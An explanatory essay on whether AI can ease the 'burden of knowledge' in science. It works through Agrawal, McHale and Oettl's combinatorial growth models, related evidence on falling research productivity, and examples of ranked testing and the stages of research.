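# Agrawal, McHale and Oettl on AI as a remedy for the burden of knowledge

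## What is the burden of knowledge, and why might AI lighten it?

As knowledge grows, each person can master a smaller share of it, so researchers train for longer, specialise more narrowly and rely more on teams. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Three other economists, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, John McHale of the University of Galway and Alexander Oettl of Georgia Tech, think artificial intelligence could ease it. In their account, new ideas come from combining old ones, but only a few of the enormous number of possible combinations are useful. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2018), they built a model of economic growth around the search for useful combinations and asked what would change if software became good at predicting where to look. In *AI in Science* (2026), they still treat research as a search but divide it into stages, and they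 expect human judgment to remain indispensable in at least some of them.

### Longer training, narrower fields, larger teams

A society keeps its knowledge when its members die, but each new member starts with none of it. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2009) reasons that if technology advances by accumulating knowledge, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or save time by specializing more narrowly, which means they need colleagues for any project that extends beyond their specialty. Either way, an individual can do less than a predecessor could, and Jones argues that this slows growth. It would help explain why productivity growth did not speed up during the twentieth century even though the number of researchers rose enormously.

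Jones tested the argument on records of US inventors from the last quarter of that century. Their average age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17% per decade. The rate at which inventors switched technological fields between consecutive patents, which Jones used to measure specialisation, fell by about 6% per decade.

These trends have other possible causes. Cheap travel and email also make teams bigger, and universities can delay careers by demanding more credentials. Comparing fields helps separate these explanations, because email reached all of them. Jones found larger teams and more specialisation in fields with a deeper base of prior knowledge, as the theory predicts. Surprisingly, age at first invention hardly varied between fields. In Jones's model, this is because people would avoid a deep field that demanded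 extra years of study for the same reward, so those who enter it specialise more instead.

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) credited Einstein with the best statement of the problem. Einstein said in 1932 that knowledge had deepened in every science, but "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". Jones illustrated the problem with aircraft, noting that two brothers built the first one, while designing and manufacturing a modern jet engine draws on some 30 PhD disciplines.

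Researchers who move away from their usual subjects tend to produce work that is less likely to be highly cited. Ryan Hill, Jones and colleagues measured this across millions of papers and patents in a 2025 *Nature* study. They scored each paper's pivot by comparing the journals it cites with those its authors had cited in their recent work, from zero for the same mix to one for entirely new territory. About 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2.2% of those with the largest. For patents, the figures were roughly 8% and 4%. The researchers call this the pivot penalty, and it has grown over time. The curve that Jones showed in San Francisco slopes downward in the 1970s, more steeply in the 1990s and more steeply still in the 2010s.

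Researchers may change fields because their work is already going badly, which would produce a penalty without any burden of knowledge. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at external shocks, such as the Covid-19 pandemic, which pushed many researchers into unfamiliar areas at once, and the penalty appeared there too. An anonymous referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data in the working-paper version but raised other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences. If journals have become less open to work by outsiders, the curve would steepen even if the fields had become no harder to learn.

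### Falling research productivity

If discovery now takes more effort, the economy as a whole should need more research to get the same growth. Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) concluded that it does in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat long-run growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, so productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. In the United States, that number has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth has, if anything, slowed. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, or some 5% a year.

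Computer chips are a clearer example because the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a steady rate, about every two years, as Moore's Law predicts. But by the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

That is a demanding measure, as Agrawal and colleagues point out in a footnote to their 2026 paper. Suppose a field's stock of ideas doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, while each scientist's yearly output rises from 10 new ideas to 15. The scientists are more productive in the everyday sense, but each now adds 0.75% to the stock per year instead of 1%, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it has fallen by a quarter. Agrawal and colleagues give semiconductors as a real example and add that, in an important sense, ideas in such a field are getting easier to find. They still use the demanding measure, to stay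 consistent with the existing literature.

### Burden or fishing out?

The burden of knowledge is one possible cause of falling research productivity. Another is fishing out, where researchers make the easiest discoveries first and the remaining ones are harder. Agrawal and colleagues associate that view with the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon, and distinguish it from Jones's burden of knowledge. In a fished-out field, even someone who had absorbed the whole literature would discover little. If the burden of knowledge is the only problem, plenty of good ideas remain, but nobody knows enough to reach them. A tool that finds the right papers for a researcher would therefore help a great deal with the burden of knowledge and hardly at all with fishing out.

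Klüppel and Knott, in *Are ideas being fished out?*, tested fishing out directly by estimating how US firms' production of new knowledge depends on existing knowledge. If ideas were being fished out, production should fall as the stock of knowledge grows, but they found that it rises. Research productivity kept declining after they allowed for knowledge and research labour, so something else must be lowering it. However, the test detects only a strong form of fishing out. The flow of new ideas can grow more slowly than the stock, and research productivity on Bloom and colleagues' measure then still falls.

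Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, doubt that ideas have become scarcer. Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from economic growth, whereas Fort and colleagues count patents, using census records of all US private-sector firms with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. A 1% increase in a firm's research spending went with 0.26% more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48% more by the mid-2010s. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster continued to have faster growth in sales per worker, but the part of firms' growth that their patents do not account for declined.

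Patents are only a subset of ideas, as Fort and colleagues concede. Patents per research dollar is also similar to output per scientist, which can rise while percentage growth per scientist falls, so the two teams' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. The teams still disagree about what holds growth back, and this matters for AI. On Bloom and colleagues' view, according to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, a new era of growth needs only more and better researchers, which AI might supply. If Fort and colleagues are right, the constraint may lie elsewhere. Jones's evidence on age, teams and narrowness holds either way, but it is in doubt whether those trends slow growth.

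### Invention as combination

The case for AI as a remedy depends on the view that new ideas come from combining old ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled this process, which resembles the way an agricultural research station breeds better plants by cross-pollinating the varieties it has. Paul Romer, whose work put ideas at the centre of growth theory, had already illustrated the same view with a children's chemistry set. As Charles Jones recounts in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the set's ingredients can be combined in more ways than there are atoms in the universe.

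Each idea is either in a combination or out of it, so every additional idea doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten ideas allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow 1,048,576. (These totals include the empty set and each idea on its own, which account for only 11 of the first total and 21 of the second.) Testing every combination of twenty ideas, at one a day, would take about 2,870 years.

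The same arithmetic shows how narrow expertise limits the combinations researchers can form. Suppose one specialist knows ten of the twenty ideas and another knows the other ten. Working separately, they can form only about 2,000 of the million-odd combinations, or one in 500, because all the others mix ideas from both halves.

Mathematicians call the rapid growth in possibilities with each added ingredient the "curse of dimensionality." Romer called it "for economic purposes, a remarkable blessing" because even if only a tiny fraction of the mixtures is valuable, the world will not run out of useful ones. Weitzman was more cautious, arguing that growth is limited by processing because people can generate far more potential ideas than they can develop into usable form. A tool that predicts which combinations are worth developing would save some of that effort, though people would still have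 to develop the ones it picks.

Human researchers cope by ignoring most of the possibilities. In San Francisco, Jones compared research to walking along an endless corridor of closed doors, most of which open onto broom closets and a few onto palaces. Opening a door takes effort, so people try the ones near those they know. Expertise also helps them rule out silly combinations. As a result, each person's creativity stays close to what they already know, and as the number of possibilities grows, each person knows a smaller fraction of them.

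According to Jones, a large language model escapes this limit because its developers train it on practically all the text available. It has far more ingredients to combine than any human expert, and querying it costs very little. If creativity amounts to search and combination, Jones sees no reason why only people should be creative. His main example was GNoME, a Google DeepMind system for finding new materials. It was trained on the known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones that it predicts to be stable. Jones likened this to labelling the doors, so that people can look well beyond their own stretch of corridor.

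GNoME does not quite fit the argument, because it is a specialised system with a limited set of ingredients. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is also specialised, and neither has anything like the breadth that is supposed to free AI from the burden of knowledge. Jones himself said when taking questions in April 2026 that the most powerful discovery tools so far were specialised ones. General language models do have the breadth, but he did not yet trust them to work without a human checking. Checking is hardest when the answer lies outside the researcher's own field, so the burden of knowledge returns in those cases. Jones also warned that choosing a door is often only the beginning of a research project, a point he develops in a model of research tasks.

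### Finding knowledge and predicting combinations

Having access to a lot of knowledge and being able to tell which parts of it will combine well are separate abilities. Agrawal and colleagues made that distinction in 2018, and their model gives each ability its own parameter. They used "search" for AI that finds existing knowledge relevant to a researcher, and "discovery" for AI that predicts which combinations will yield something valuable. (Their 2026 paper uses "search" more loosely, for hunting through combinations as well.)

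Agrawal, McHale and Oettl use BenchSci as their example of finding existing knowledge. Its software helps scientists choose compounds for drug-discovery experiments, notably antibodies that serve as reagents. Reports on how well each compound works are scattered through millions of papers and written up with little standardisation. The software extracts the results so that scientists can compare them. Finding knowledge keeps getting harder because the stock of scientific papers grows by an estimated 8 to 9% a year, doubling every eight or nine years.

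Atomwise works on a different problem, using deep learning to predict which molecules might make safe and effective drugs. Researchers then investigate the promising candidates in more detail. There are far too many possible compounds to try them all, and no literature search can find results for a molecule that nobody has made. Deep Genomics, another of the paper's examples, predicts what a change in DNA will do inside a cell, where the possible variations are similarly numerous. A chemist who remembered every published paper would still need predictions like these. They could help even in a field where the obvious discoveries have already been made, by identifying good candidates that chemists would otherwise miss among the poor ones.

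## How does the 2018 model work, and what does it predict?

Agrawal and colleagues expect AI that finds knowledge to raise φ (phi), their parameter for how much of the world's knowledge a researcher can reach. They expect AI that predicts good combinations of knowledge to raise θ (theta), which represents how well researchers turn combinations into discoveries. In the model, better access permanently raises the economy's growth rate, while better prediction raises it only temporarily. If the improvement in prediction never wears off, however, growth accelerates without limit.

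### From knowledge to discoveries

In the model, A is the number of ideas known to the world, and a researcher can reach A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. This includes ideas the researcher can look up as well as those they remember. If A is 10,000 and φ is 0.5, the researcher reaches 100 ideas, or 1% of the total. If A grows to a million and φ stays the same, the researcher reaches 1,000 ideas, but these are only 0.1% of the total. The model represents the burden of knowledge as this shrinking share. If φ rose to 0.75 while A was still 10,000, the researcher would reach 1,000 ideas, or 10%.

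Since each extra idea doubles the number of possible combinations, the researcher has Z = 2^(A^φ) to choose from. For 100 ideas, Z has 31 digits, and for 1,000 ideas it has 302. Most of these combinations are worthless, and people have already found many of the good ones. The model therefore needs a rule for how many become discoveries:

discoveries per researcher = β × (Z^θ − 1) / θ

β (beta) scales output up or down, and θ lies between 0 and 1. At θ = 1, discoveries rise linearly with the number of combinations. As θ falls towards 0, the formula approaches β × ln(2) × A^φ, so discoveries rise linearly only with the number of ideas the researcher can reach. For values in between, when there are many combinations, 1% more combinations produces roughly θ% more discoveries.

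When θ = 0, research resembles tinkering. A researcher who starts from a combination that works and adds or removes one idea at a time has 100 changes to try if there are 100 ideas, and 200 if there are 200. A higher θ means the researcher can search further from the starting point. That helps most where ideas interact, because a change that fails by itself may succeed alongside another. Agrawal and colleagues take this account of search from Stuart Kauffman's work on "rugged landscapes" and think deep learning may be especially good at searching them.

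The last step is to add up the researchers. Some of them duplicate each other's discoveries, so L researchers count as only L^λ, with λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, then 50 researchers discover as much as about seven who never overlap. For the whole economy:

new ideas per period = β × L^λ × (Z^θ − 1) / θ

Suppose A = 100, L = 50, β = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.3, so that each researcher reaches about four ideas. The economy then produces 1.95 new ideas per period at θ = 0 and 4.21 at θ = 0.5. With φ at 0.1, the same rise in θ lifts output only from 0.78 to 1.04. Prediction is worth more to researchers who can reach more knowledge, so the two kinds of AI reinforce each other. (The paper's own chart for these settings has an axis that stops at 3.5, too low to show 4.21. A stray factor of ln 2, which turns up in one of the paper's later equations, could explain the gap.)

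Agrawal and colleagues call θ the "fishing-out/complexity parameter". They expect it to depend on which combinations nature allows, how hard the useful ones are to find, and which paths earlier inventors took. AI can help with finding useful combinations and perhaps with choosing a path, but it cannot make a useless combination useful. A weakness of θ is that it combines all these factors in one number, so a low value could mean either that a field has little left to discover or that its discoveries are hard to find. AI would help far more in the second case.

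### Why larger teams gain from θ

Researchers can also reach more ideas by pooling what they know. In an extension of the model, a team of m people with no overlap in their knowledge can reach m × A^φ ideas, so each new member multiplies the number of possible combinations. Whether pooling increases output depends on θ. With φ = 0.3, A = 100 and β = 0.1, ten researchers produce 2.76 ideas per period at θ = 0, however they divide into teams. At θ = 0.1, two separate teams of five produce 5.9 between them, and one team of ten produces 14.8. The larger team can combine ideas from both halves, and at this higher θ its members search well enough to benefit from those combinations.

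A team forms only if an organiser knows all its members. Among 50 researchers, the average feasible team has about 4.5 people if the organiser has a 10% chance of knowing any given researcher, and about 8.3 if the chance is 20%. Email and file sharing may raise that chance, and in the model they help more when prediction is good. In practice the gains would be smaller, because teammates know many of the same things and separate teams duplicate each other's work, and the paper has parameters for both effects.

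In the model's long run, however, θ is zero and team size does not affect total output. Benjamin Jones used the growth of teams as some of his main evidence for the burden of knowledge, but the model's long run does not explain that growth. The model represents the burden only as a falling share of accessible ideas, and its researchers do not spend years in training or choose how narrowly to specialise.

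### Long-run growth

With θ at zero, the flow of new ideas is β × ln(2) × L^λ × A^φ. This equation has the same form as the one in Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, and Agrawal and colleagues use the rest of that model unchanged. People either do research or produce goods. Each idea is a design for a new input to production, and in the long run output per person grows at the same rate as the stock of ideas.

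That rate follows from a short calculation. Dividing the flow of new ideas by A gives the growth rate of the stock:

growth rate = β × ln(2) × L^λ / A^(1−φ)

This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the population grows at rate n and the number of researchers keeps pace, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives a long-run growth rate for A of λn / (1 − φ).

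With λ = 1 and population growth of 1% a year, the economy grows at 2% if φ is 0.5 and at 4% if φ is 0.75, so better access to knowledge that raises φ by this much permanently doubles the growth rate. With no population growth, long-run growth is zero for any φ below 1, because researchers continue to have ideas but each year's ideas add a smaller percentage to the stock. In this model, AI makes a growing research workforce more effective but cannot substitute for one. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately leave aside AI that does researchers' jobs. If software could do the whole job, L could grow much faster than the population.

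Neither β nor θ appears in the long-run formula, so raising either of them lifts growth only temporarily, though the effect can last more than a century. In an economy with φ = 0.5 that is growing at 2%, a new technology that doubles β immediately raises growth to 4% if the share of people in research stays the same. Growth is still about 2.9% after fifty years and 2.5% after a century. The stock of ideas eventually becomes four times as large as it would have been.

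### A route to a singularity

Growth settles down in this way only if θ fades to zero. Agrawal and colleagues show that if θ stays above zero, the number of combinations grows so much faster than the stock of ideas that the growth rate must eventually start rising and keep rising forever, even with a fixed number of researchers.

A tiny θ only delays the turning point. With φ = 0.5, growth starts to accelerate once A passes about 53,000 if θ is 0.01, or about 5.3 million if θ is 0.001. Taken literally, the equation makes the stock of ideas infinite at a finite date, which is impossible in a real economy.

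Agrawal and colleagues present this as a possible route to an "economic singularity", a term they take from William Nordhaus, who examined in 2015 whether rapid progress in computing could spread through the economy until growth accelerated sharply. That would require the products of the fast-improving sector to replace those of the slower ones, and Nordhaus judged it highly unlikely on the evidence. Agrawal and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which AI changes how people make discoveries in many fields at once. They say AI could alter the production of knowledge "perhaps modestly, perhaps dramatically".

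### Does θ have to fade?

Whether the model ends in steady growth or a singularity thus depends on what happens to θ. Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls as knowledge grows and eventually reaches zero, because the growing number of combinations will overwhelm any search technology. This assumption is plausible, but they do not derive it from anything else in the model. They also say that the 1995 model appeals to them as an end point because it avoids runaway growth.

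The assumption also needs to be stronger than the paper makes it. Suppose φ is 0.5 and θ shrinks towards zero as 1/A^0.25. When A is 10,000, θ is 0.1 and Z^θ is about 1,000. When A reaches 100 million, θ has fallen to 0.01, but Z^θ is a number with 31 digits. Growth explodes even though search power is fading, because the number of combinations grows faster than θ shrinks. The paper gives no argument about how fast θ shrinks, but getting back to the 1995 formula requires θ × A^φ to go to zero as well, so search power must fade faster than researchers' reach expands.

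Charles Jones avoids the problem in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), where combinations produce steady growth without a fading θ. Each combination is a recipe of random quality, and most are bad. When Romer presented the arithmetic of combinations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" In Jones's model, producers use only the best recipe they have found.

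If excellent recipes are rare enough, even a huge increase in the number of recipes improves the best one only gradually. Suppose recipes become rarer by the same proportion with each extra point of quality. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, the best of which scores about 7.5 on average. Twenty ingredients make 1,048,576 recipes, and the best scores about 14.4. Doubling the ingredients therefore multiplies the number of recipes by 1,024 but only about doubles the quality of the best one. Quality grows roughly as fast as the number of ingredients that researchers have worked through, and that number grows steadily as long as the research workforce does.

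This too depends on how quickly good recipes are assumed to become rare. A bell curve gives steady growth, as do several other standard distributions. If the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve instead, there are more outstanding recipes and growth accelerates. If outstanding recipes are much rarer, growth dies away. *Recipes and Economic Growth* does make a testable prediction, that steady growth requires more and more new ideas because each is a small improvement. Patents and academic publications have risen strongly, with US patents reaching 390,000 in 2019. But the 2018 model also implies a growing flow of ideas, so these counts do not favour either model.

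Jones's model is also poorly suited to studying AI that predicts. It treats the quality of each recipe as independent of the others, even when two recipes share nearly all their ingredients. Testing a thousand recipes would therefore reveal nothing about the next one, and a system like Atomwise's would have no pattern to learn. Jones mentions related recipes as a useful extension but does not pursue it. He uses the model to show that combinatorial growth need not explode, but it can't be used to test whether good prediction would cause an explosion.

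### Is φ really between 0 and 1?

The doubling of growth from better access depends on φ being positive and fairly close to 1, but US data suggest that φ is negative. Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues used a version of the same 1995 model to estimate how fast research productivity falls as technology advances. In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, each 1% rise in the economy's productivity goes with a fall of about 3.4% in research productivity. Subtracting 3.4 from 1 gives the equivalent φ in the 2018 model, about −2.4.

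A negative φ means that the more people know, the fewer new ideas a given group of researchers produces. The 2018 model cannot represent this, because at φ = −2.4 a researcher would have access to less than one idea. φ remains well below zero even after allowing for duplicated work. When Bloom and colleagues did this by setting λ to 0.75, they found that research productivity fell by 4.1% a year instead of 5.3%.

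AI's effect on growth depends on the starting value of φ. At φ = −2.4 and with population growth of 1%, long-run growth is about 0.29%. Raising φ by 0.25 would increase growth only to about 0.32%, whereas the same change took it from 2% to 4% in the earlier example.

But the estimate varies enormously with what counts as progress, as these examples from Bloom and colleagues show:

| Measure of progress | Fall in research productivity per 1% of progress | Implied φ |
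|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 3.4% | −2.4 |
| Corn yields (two estimates) | 7.2% and 4.5% | −6.2 and −3.5 |
| Cotton yields (two estimates) | 2.5% and −0.9% | −1.5 and 1.9 |
| Sales of listed firms | 1.1% | −0.1 |
| Stock-market value of listed firms | 0.9% | 0.1 |
| Computer chips (Moore's Law) | 0.2% | 0.8 |

Only chips fall well within the 2018 model's range. The stock-market measure is barely inside it, and one of the cotton estimates is above it.

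None of these measures counts ideas directly, and an essay published by the OECD shows how much the choice of measure can matter. From 1980 to 2008, US corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, while agricultural research as a whole stayed roughly constant. Yields went from about 100 bushels to 150, so their annual growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%. But if progress is measured in bushels, φ is zero, because the same research effort added the same amount no matter how high yields already were.

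Growth in the whole economy depends on how much each new idea adds to productivity. Suppose φ is 0.5 when measured in ideas, but productivity grows only a seventh as fast as the stock of ideas, so doubling the stock raises productivity by about 10%. Research productivity would then fall by about 3.5% for every 1% rise in the economy's productivity, close to what Bloom and colleagues found. *Recipes and Economic Growth* has the same structure, in which knowledge helps researchers find more ideas but each idea contributes less. Fort and colleagues' finding that patents per research dollar have risen also fits this structure, to the extent that patents measure ideas.

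Agrawal and colleagues would have to change their model to use this defence, because in it productivity grows exactly as fast as ideas. With that change, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.75 would still double long-run growth, but from about 0.3% to 0.6% instead of from 2% to 4%. So a positive φ can be consistent with the evidence on US productivity, but the gain from AI is then much smaller.

### What AI would have to change

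In the 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues do not estimate φ, θ or β, or AI's effect on any of them. They say only that tools such as Google and BenchSci should increase φ. That is a stronger claim than saying such tools help researchers find more.

In the earlier example of a world with 10,000 ideas, each researcher reaches 100. A tool that lets everyone reach ten times as many gives them 1,000, the same number as raising φ from 0.5 to 0.75. But when the stock has grown to a million ideas, the tenfold tool gives access to 10,000 and the higher φ to about 32,000, and the gap keeps widening as the stock grows. In the long run the tenfold tool works like a higher β, so growth jumps and then slowly returns to its old rate. Growth stays higher only if AI multiplies researchers' reach by more and more as knowledge accumulates. A survey of how much these tools help scientists today could not show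 which kind of improvement they provide.

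## Why might better search not bring faster discovery?

Better search speeds up discovery only as far as the rest of the research process allows. In the 2018 model, researchers search among all the ideas they can reach. Later papers by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl address the more practical problem of a laboratory with far more candidate designs than it can test. AI can rank the candidates, but people still have to decide what to look for and then test the candidates.

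### Testing down a ranked list

The idea of prioritized search comes from Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), published in *Research Policy* in 2024. They think a search over all ideas would suit an AI with something like human general intelligence, whereas the tools in use mostly search a fixed set of designs, such as molecules or amino-acid sequences. A predictive model gives each design a probability of success. The innovator tests the most promising design first and continues down the list until a test succeeds or the next one is not worth its cost.

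Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate molecules, exactly one of which works. Finding it is worth 200, and each test costs 1. Testing at random, the company would need about 500 tests on average. That would cost more than finding the molecule is worth, so the company never starts.

Now suppose AI ranks the molecules, with a 50% chance that the winner is somewhere in the top 50. The company tests up to 50 molecules and stops early if it succeeds, which takes about 38 tests on average. A 50% chance of winning 200 is worth 100, so the expected profit is about 62. If all 50 tests fail, the company gives up, because the winner could be any of the other 950. A better system, with a 90% chance of putting the winner in the top 5, cuts the average to about three tests and raises the profit to about 177.

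The amount of testing thus rises from none to 38 and then falls to 3. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) had already found in *Superhuman Science* that better prediction can raise or lower the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation. A company that needs only one drug stops testing at the first success, while one that can sell every useful material it finds will test every candidate whose chance of success is above some threshold. In the second case, AI that raises more candidates above that threshold increases testing.

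Expensive tests can make a good prediction worthless. If each test cost 3 instead of 1, the company that used the top-50 ranking would lose about 13 on average, so it would not start testing, even though the ranking would be just as accurate. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI may not appear without a large investment in testing.

Slow tests can also delay discovery. If each one takes a week, running 50 in turn could take nearly a year. Running all 50 at once takes a week, but the company then pays for every test, and its expected profit falls from 62 to 50. If tests are fast, the company can run them one at a time without a long delay and stop as soon as one succeeds. Agrawal and colleagues therefore see large potential benefits in policies that speed up testing, and they point to "self-driving labs", where a robot runs each test and an AI uses the result to choose the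 next. In 2023, the Canadian government awarded one of its largest ever research grants to work of this kind.

Prediction systems learn from failed tests as well as successful ones, but companies have little reason to publish their failures, as Agrawal and colleagues warn in *Superhuman Science*. Companies also have little reason to test designs in sparsely explored areas, where success is unlikely but the data would help everyone.

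### From question to test

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues add two earlier stages, so that research runs from a question to an idea, a design and a test. Their main example is the search for a small-molecule drug:

| Stage | In drug discovery | What its productivity means |
|---|---|---|
| Question (α) | Noticing that no known molecule binds to a malfunctioning protein | Chance that the team comes up with a question in a given period |
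| Idea (β) | Working out which family of molecules might contain one that does | Chance of a good enough idea, relative to the stock of knowledge A |
| Design (γ) | Choosing particular molecules | Chance that a test succeeds |
| Testing (δ) | Checking whether each molecule binds | Number of tests per scientist in a given period |

Overall research productivity is the product of the four:

research productivity = α × β × γ × δ

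Multiplying this by A gives the number of successful designs per scientist. Suppose that in any year a team has a 50% chance of finding a question and, if it does, a 20% chance of finding an idea. Each test has a 1% chance of success, and a scientist can run ten a year. The team then produces 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.01 successes per scientist per year. If AI raises each test's chance of success to 10%, output rises to 0.1.

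This tenfold gain does not mean that the team discovers anything sooner. In the model, a team has just enough scientists to run the tests it expects to need. At a 1% success rate, it needs about 100 tests and therefore ten scientists, while at 10% it needs ten tests and one scientist. Either way, it finds a question and an idea only once every ten years on average, so it makes one discovery per decade. Better design lets one scientist make a discovery that would otherwise take ten, but discovery as a whole speeds up only if the other nine can find good questions and ideas of their own.

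Drugs also have to pass tests that take far longer than checking whether a molecule binds. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, a talk to business economists, Oettl (2026) says AI can screen billions of candidate molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. In chip design, AI can lay out circuits in hours instead of months, but engineers still have to choose the architecture, and factories still have to produce reliable chips. Software is different because its tests also run on computers, so AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times without waiting for a laboratory.

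### Where AI search works

AI has so far helped most with design, which Agrawal and colleagues explain with three conditions from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A problem must have too many combinations to try them all, a clear objective on which to train the system, and enough real or simulated data. The Hassabis hypothesis, as they call it, is that many problems meet these conditions and cannot be solved in other ways.

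Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a useful answer. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech wanted to find metal-organic frameworks, a type of porous crystal, that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. The number of possible frameworks is vast, the objective is clear, and the team had results from 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations. Yet critics found problems with how well the proposed materials would bind carbon dioxide. One of the researchers replied that the team had not set out to "conclusively identify new materials". Simulated data can satisfy the third condition but still predict laboratory results poorly.

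### The case for human judgment

Many research problems do not meet the conditions, and Agrawal and colleagues expect that some of these will still require human judgment. They use "judgment" to mean the ability to see what matters in a situation, weigh conflicting aims and guess at causes.

A study by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan shows how this might work when researchers are looking for a question. A defendant's appearance strongly predicts whether a judge will order detention before trial, but researchers didn't know which features mattered. The economists used an algorithm to alter mug shots so that release became more likely, then asked people to describe what had changed. People noticed that the defendants looked better groomed and fuller in the face. Although the algorithm had found the pattern, people had to put it into words before anyone could test it as a hypothesis.

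Finding an idea often takes what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, a guess at what would explain a surprising fact. Agrawal and colleagues think people are especially good at this when there is little data. In design, someone has to decide how much extra risk a more effective drug is worth, and in testing, whether the evidence shows a cause.

These examples show what people contribute now, but they do not show that AI could not do the same. Agrawal and colleagues accept this, and their claim is mainly about the next ten years or so. People know many things they cannot put into words. This was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write out the rules for AI, but a neural network may be able to learn such knowledge from examples.

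AI has been catching up quickly with people on one of Agrawal and colleagues' own examples, the ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. They call this a quintessential case of abduction. When the second version of the test was released in 2025, AI systems at first scored in the low single digits. By January 2026, the best had reached 54.2%, compared with 60% for individual people. Agrawal and colleagues expected the gap to narrow further but to persist across the wide range of areas where human judgment excels. Even a perfect score would not show that AI can choose a research question worth asking, because each puzzle has a right answer and has already been chosen by someone else.

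### Scientists who know how to use AI

If people remain necessary, the benefits of AI also depend on whether they can use it. *AI in Science* draws on a companion paper in which Agrawal and colleagues distinguish ordinary workers from "AI experts", who know both their field and how to use AI in it. Better AI increases the range of tasks where those skills help, and it raises productivity more when there are more experts. It also tends to raise experts' pay relative to other workers', but training more experts narrows that gap.

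Oettl presented preliminary evidence from Google's 2018 release of BERT, a language model that made it much easier to analyse text. He grouped subfields of the social sciences and humanities by how many AI experts they had before the release. Afterwards, the share of AI experts grew more in the subfields that had started with more of them. This is consistent with Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model, but his chart includes no measure of discoveries, so it does not test the model's main prediction, which is about productivity.

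In another version of the model, everyone can use AI but people differ in their other skills. AI may then open a task to people without specialist training, or restrict it to a few experts. Overall productivity depends on how evenly people are spread across the tasks. With two equally important tasks, for example, a 50–50 split of staff gives a productivity score of 50, while a 90–10 split gives only 30, the square root of 90 × 10. Agrawal and colleagues think such an imbalance could occur in materials science, where AI may draw people into design and leave too few making the materials.

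### Two changes since 2018

The growth formula in *AI in Science* is simpler than the one from 2018. With S scientists, it is:

new ideas per period = research productivity × A × S

Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of the stock of ideas equals research productivity × S. If AI doubles the productivity of any stage, the growth rate doubles permanently, even with a fixed number of scientists. In the 2018 model, only better access to knowledge had a permanent effect on growth, and that effect required a growing research workforce.

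This more optimistic result follows from making new ideas proportional to A, which Agrawal and colleagues say requires strong assumptions. One of these, that the chance of finding an idea is β × A, is a good approximation when the chance is small but cannot hold forever. If the chance starts at 10% and A grows by 2% a year, it reaches 100% after about 115 years and then keeps rising, which is impossible for a probability. In their exact formula, the chance levels off below 100%, so the team's output also levels off and growth slows.

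The formula also fits the historical record poorly. If research productivity had stayed constant, growth would have risen in proportion to the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues found instead that research productivity has fallen steeply. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge the fall, but their four stages don't explain it.

The new model no longer includes the burden of knowledge, which could have explained why better search might not bring faster discovery. In the 2018 model, a researcher could reach only A^φ of the A ideas, whereas the team now searches combinations of all of them. Agrawal and colleagues still expect tools such as Google's NotebookLM and Gemini Deep Research to help scientists cope with the literature, but in the new model that help could appear only as higher productivity at one of the stages, most naturally in finding ideas.

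The symbols have also changed meaning. φ now describes how much of the space of combinations a team can search, which is close to what θ meant in the 2018 paper. β was a general scale factor and is now the productivity of finding ideas. A result about φ or β in one paper therefore does not apply to the same symbol in the other.

### How much does one slow stage matter?

Agrawal and colleagues say that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back the whole process, but their formula makes bottlenecks easy to overcome. It multiplies the stages together, so a thousandfold gain in testing speed makes research a thousand times as productive, however badly the other stages are going. Design has a ceiling, since a test cannot succeed more than 100% of the time, but that ceiling does not depend on the other stages.

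Adding up the time each stage takes gives a speedup far below a thousandfold. If four stages take a year each and AI makes one of them instant, the project takes three years instead of four, so research is only a third faster. The team can do better by moving money from the instant stage to the other three. If those stages speed up in proportion to their budgets, each takes nine months and the project takes 27 months instead of 48, which makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

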